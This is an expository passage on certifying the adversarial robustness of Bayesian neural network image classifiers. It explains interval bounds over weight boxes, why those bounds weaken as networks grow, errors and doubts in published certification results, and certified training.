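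Adversarial training may make a Bayesian network's uncertainty less useful for detecting attacks. If training reduced IG-BNN's penalty on information gain to zero, epistemic uncertainty could not distinguish a clean image from its attacked version. That is reasonable for a network meant to classify attacked images correctly, but the uncertainty would give no warning when the network misclassified one.

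Arce and colleagues' test on attacked images of digits and clothing gives some evidence that training on attacks can make selective prediction more reliable. But all the networks in it were Bayesian, so it doesn't show whether the posterior contributes. One could test this by running PGD+ on an adversarially trained BNN and on an ensemble of adversarially trained deterministic networks, matched for clean and robust accuracy, and comparing how many attacks each detects at the same false alarm rate.

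## What can be proved about the robustness of Bayesian networks

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no input within the budget changes the network's answer for a given image, whatever method the attacker uses. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof, is therefore a lower bound. If PGD leaves 80% accuracy and the proofs cover 75% of images, the true robust accuracy is between 75% and 80%, and a dispute about step sizes or weight draws can affect only those five points.

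These certificates concern individual images, unlike the PAC-Bayes bounds in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, which limit average loss on new data. Certification methods overestimate how much a network's output can change, so they may fail to certify an image even when no attack could change its classification. A certified accuracy of zero therefore doesn't show that a network is vulnerable.

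### Probabilistic and decision robustness

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines two properties of a BNN. Both use a region T of inputs, usually all those within ε of a test image, and a set S of safe outputs, such as those that give the true class the highest score.

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole region:

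$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \mathrm{Prob}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big(f(x,w)\in S \ \text{ for all } x\in T\big)$$

Decision robustness concerns the mean prediction. It holds if the class with the highest average probability is the true class y at every point of the region:

$$\arg\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[p(c\mid x,w)\big] = y \quad \text{for all } x\in T$$

A BNN can have either property without the other. Suppose there are two classes and three equally probable networks. Each network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 over most of the region but only 0.2 in one part of it, and these parts don't overlap between networks. Every network misclassifies some inputs, so P_safe is zero. Yet the mean probability of the true class never falls below (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67, so the BNN's decision is robust.

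Now suppose that 60% of the posterior gives the true class a probability of 0.55 throughout the region, and the rest gives it 0.1. P_safe is 0.6, but the mean probability is 0.37 and the BNN is wrong everywhere in the region.

Robust accuracy corresponds to decision robustness, because a BNN's output is its mean prediction. Probabilistic robustness can be much lower. Each of IG-BNN's weight sets scored 0% under an attack aimed at that set alone, so its probabilistic robustness could be close to zero even if its mean prediction stayed correct under every attack.

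Both properties refer to the approximate posterior the BNN uses. A certificate is therefore valid however crude the approximation is, but it does not apply to exact Bayesian inference.

### Boxes of weights

No one can check every network in a continuous posterior separately, so Wicker and colleagues check whole boxes of them at once:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it by giving each weight an interval.
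2. Propagate the input region and the weight box through the layers together, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every unit.
3. If every output within the final limits is safe, mark the box as safe.
4. Repeat with new draws, then add up the posterior probability of the safe boxes.

In the second step, only four combinations need checking, because the smallest and largest values of a product always occur at the ends of the two intervals. For example, a network might have one input x between 0.4 and 0.6, one ReLU unit, and two weights, the first between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 1.8 and 2.2. The hidden unit is then between 0.36 and 0.66, and the output is between 0.65 and 1.45. With the weights fixed at 1 and 2, the output would be between 0.8 and 1.2, so the weight intervals double the width of the range.

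If every output above 0.5 counts as safe, the whole box is safe. Let the weights have independent Gaussian posteriors with means 1 and 2 and standard deviations 0.05 and 0.1. Each interval then extends two standard deviations either side of the mean and contains 95.4% of its weight's probability. The box contains 0.954², or 91%, of the posterior probability, so P_safe is at least 0.91. The true value is almost exactly 1, and using more boxes would bring the bound closer to it.

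An upper bound on P_safe comes from boxes in which every network is unsafe. For decision robustness, boxes J_i that don't overlap give a lower bound on the mean probability of the true class:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_i P(J_i)\,\min_{x'\in T,\; w\in J_i} p(y\mid x',w) \quad \text{for all } x\in T$$

If one box contains 91% of the posterior and the true class gets a probability of at least 0.8 everywhere in it, the lower bound on that class's predictive probability is about 0.73, counting the 9% outside the box as zero. This certifies the decision when there are two classes.

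Bounds are simpler to compute with HMC because it represents the posterior as a finite list of draws. Each box of weights shrinks to a single point, and no posterior probability is lost between boxes. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, computing a bound took 0.07 seconds for an HMC network and 0.54 seconds for a variational one.

### Where the bounds become loose

Interval propagation bounds each unit separately, without accounting for dependencies between units. Suppose two hidden units both equal the input x, which is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval propagation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Linear bound propagation reduces them by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs and weights, but it takes more computation.

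The decision bound also loses much of the benefit of averaging, because it uses the worst input for each box separately. In the example with three networks, the bound would be 0.2, the average of three minimums of 0.2, although the mean prediction never falls below 0.67. The method therefore can't certify robustness that comes from networks failing on different perturbations.

The most severe loss comes from the number of weights. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the probability inside a box shrinks exponentially as this number grows. An interval of three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7% of a Gaussian, but a box made of 1,000 such intervals contains less than 8%. Adding boxes of the same size doesn't help, because the number needed also grows exponentially.

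A larger box is harder to certify. For a network with 100,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box that contains half the posterior probability must extend about 4.5 standard deviations on either side of each mean. Every network in the box has to be safe, including those with thousands of weights at their extremes at once, which the posterior would almost never produce.

### Doubts about the published bounds

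This calculation casts doubt on some results in the 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues. They divided the inputs of the collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million regions and certified 74% of them as safe, meaning that P_safe was above 0.98. For each region they used five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations from a draw from the posterior. They report that these networks have about 5,000 parameters. Even a box of that size centred on the posterior mean would contain only 0.9876⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the probability, or about 10⁻²⁷, so five boxes cannot add up to 0.98. Either the paper misstates its settings or the code overestimated the probability of the boxes.

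The same doubt applies to the paper's variational networks for images, which have far more weights. On MNIST, a network with 128 hidden units had an average lower bound above 0.5 for the true class up to ε = 0.075. Wicker and colleagues also certified that the MNIST network stayed below 40% confidence in every class when given clothing images from FashionMNIST, up to ε = 0.06. If this certificate is sound, it would be a rare guarantee against attacks that make BNNs confident about images unlike their training data.

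Their largest network, with 471,000 parameters, had to distinguish two kinds of German traffic sign. At ε = 2/255, they report certifying 53.8% of 250 test images. If the two signs were equally common, a network that always gave the same answer would be certifiably correct on about half the images, so the result would be weak even if the bounds are right. Ordinary training gave 98% accuracy but no certificates, and training for robustness lowered accuracy to 72%.

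Batten and colleagues found an error in the code of a 2020 paper, an earlier version of this work. The code combined the intervals for each weight across all the boxes and then multiplied the results, when it should have computed the probability of each box and added those probabilities.

Suppose there are two weights, and one box contains the lower half of both while another contains the upper half of both. Each box has a probability of 0.25, so their total probability is 0.5. The faulty code would report 1, because the boxes' intervals together cover the whole range of each weight. Batten and colleagues asked two other researchers to check the code without telling them what to look for, and both found the same error. Batten and colleagues do not say whether the 2023 code also has this error.

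### Boxes that grow

Batten and colleagues replaced the fixed boxes with boxes that start small around each draw and grow until the safety check fails. A second version of their algorithm uses gradients to extend the box further on the sides where changing a weight leaves the output unaffected or makes it safer. They proved that both versions give bounds at least as tight as fixed boxes do with the same draws and starting size.

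The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe in per cent, with the error in the 2020 code corrected and each method allowed the same number of propagations per image.

| Data | Hidden layers | ε | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 × 128 units | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST | 1 × 512 units | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST | 2 × 50 units | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
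| MNIST | 2 × 512 units | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST | 2 × 1,024 units | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

The improvement is large for networks with one hidden layer and small or absent for the wide networks with two. The budgets are far below the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues used in their attacks on MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, the budget is zero, so the bound covers only the variation in the weights on unaltered images, and only the last three layers of the network have random weights.

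The weights in most of these networks also barely vary. In the MNIST networks taken from the 2020 paper, they have standard deviations of about 0.00001. Batten and colleagues trained the network with two layers of 50 units to have a broader posterior, but its standard deviations are still only about 0.001. They say their methods are still extremely sensitive to the number of parameters, and suggest that propagating the bounds more tightly would help.

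### Training for certificates

A network is easier to certify if its training already takes the bounds into account. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, put the bounds into the likelihood. For each image and each set of weights, the likelihood becomes a mixture of the ordinary probability of the true class and its lowest value within the budget:

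$$p(y\mid x,w) = \lambda\,p_{\text{clean}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{worst}}$$

They set λ to 0.25, so the worst case has three times the weight of the clean image. Finding the exact worst case is too hard, so they use interval propagation to compute a lower bound on p_worst. The bound combines the lowest possible score for the true class with the highest possible score for every other class. If a network with two classes gives the true class a score of 3 and the other a score of 0.5 on the clean image, p_clean is 0.92. If the true class's score could fall to 2 and the other's could rise to 1, the bound is 0.73. The likelihood is then 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.73 = 0.78.

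PGD could also estimate p_worst, but any attack may miss the worst input and so overestimate the probability. The method instead raises a lower bound, which guarantees a minimum, because raising an overestimate might not improve the true worst case. The bound is differentiable, so the method works with HMC and with several kinds of variational inference.

Wicker and colleagues certify the trained network's mean prediction over a fixed set of weight draws. They bound each drawn network separately and average the bounds. Because the draws are fixed, the method needs no weight boxes and avoids the problem of vanishing probability. The certificate is exact for a BNN that keeps the same draws. If the BNN draws new weights for every prediction, the result is guaranteed only with high probability.

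The MNIST and FashionMNIST experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of 512 units and a budget of ε = 0.1. The best certified accuracies were about 75% on MNIST and 73% on FashionMNIST. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network and a budget of 1/255. The best certified accuracy was about 50%, and clean accuracy was around 60%. The main text describes this network as having two convolutional layers of 32 filters and a dense layer of 512 units, but the supplement lists convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a dense layer of 100 units.

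On MNIST, certified accuracy was zero both for BNNs trained in the ordinary way and for those trained on PGD examples, although the latter kept about 80% accuracy under attack. Part of this difference arises because interval training favours networks with tight interval bounds, which are easier to analyse. Wicker and colleagues therefore also used linear bounds to measure the largest budget they could certify for each image. Interval training roughly doubled this budget compared with either alternative.

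### The faulty attack

This paper's attack was faulty. It left an HMC network with about 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST at ε = 0.1, but Feng and colleagues expect about 6% after correction.

The certificates don't depend on this code, because they are computed by adding and multiplying intervals, without following a loss gradient or searching for an adversarial example. A valid certificate also limits how far a corrected attack can lower accuracy, so no attack within the budget can bring a network with 73% certified accuracy down to 6%. The 40% figure therefore probably belongs to an HMC network trained with the ordinary likelihood, for which the certificates gave almost no guarantee. Wicker and colleagues had warned that such a network might withstand PGD and still fail under another attack.

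The fault does cast doubt on the PGD accuracies they used to support the earlier claim that methods closer to the true posterior are more robust. If the same code also produced the training examples for the PGD-trained networks, those networks' adversarial training was weaker than intended.

### Certified deterministic networks

Wicker and colleagues describe their 50% result on CIFAR-10 as comparable to the state of the art for deterministic networks, citing work from 2019. The 2023 paper makes a similar claim for MNIST, but it compares two different quantities, an average lower bound on probability and a deterministic network's accuracy under attack.

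The interval method came from 2018 work on deterministic networks by Sven Gowal and others, whose results were already much stronger than those in the 2021 paper on BNNs. They certified more than 90% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 and about 30% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, respectively three and eight times the budgets in the 2021 paper. Their networks were also larger, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of random weights. Feng and colleagues note that certified guarantees in general still apply only to perturbations much smaller than the standard attack budgets.

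The papers on BNNs don't compare them with deterministic networks that have the same architecture and interval training. The certification method gives the BNN no advantage in such a comparison. With fixed draws of the weights, the bound for the mean prediction is an average of the bounds for single networks, and computing it takes one propagation per draw. With a Gaussian posterior, the weights are also intervals, which makes the bounds looser than those for a deterministic network.
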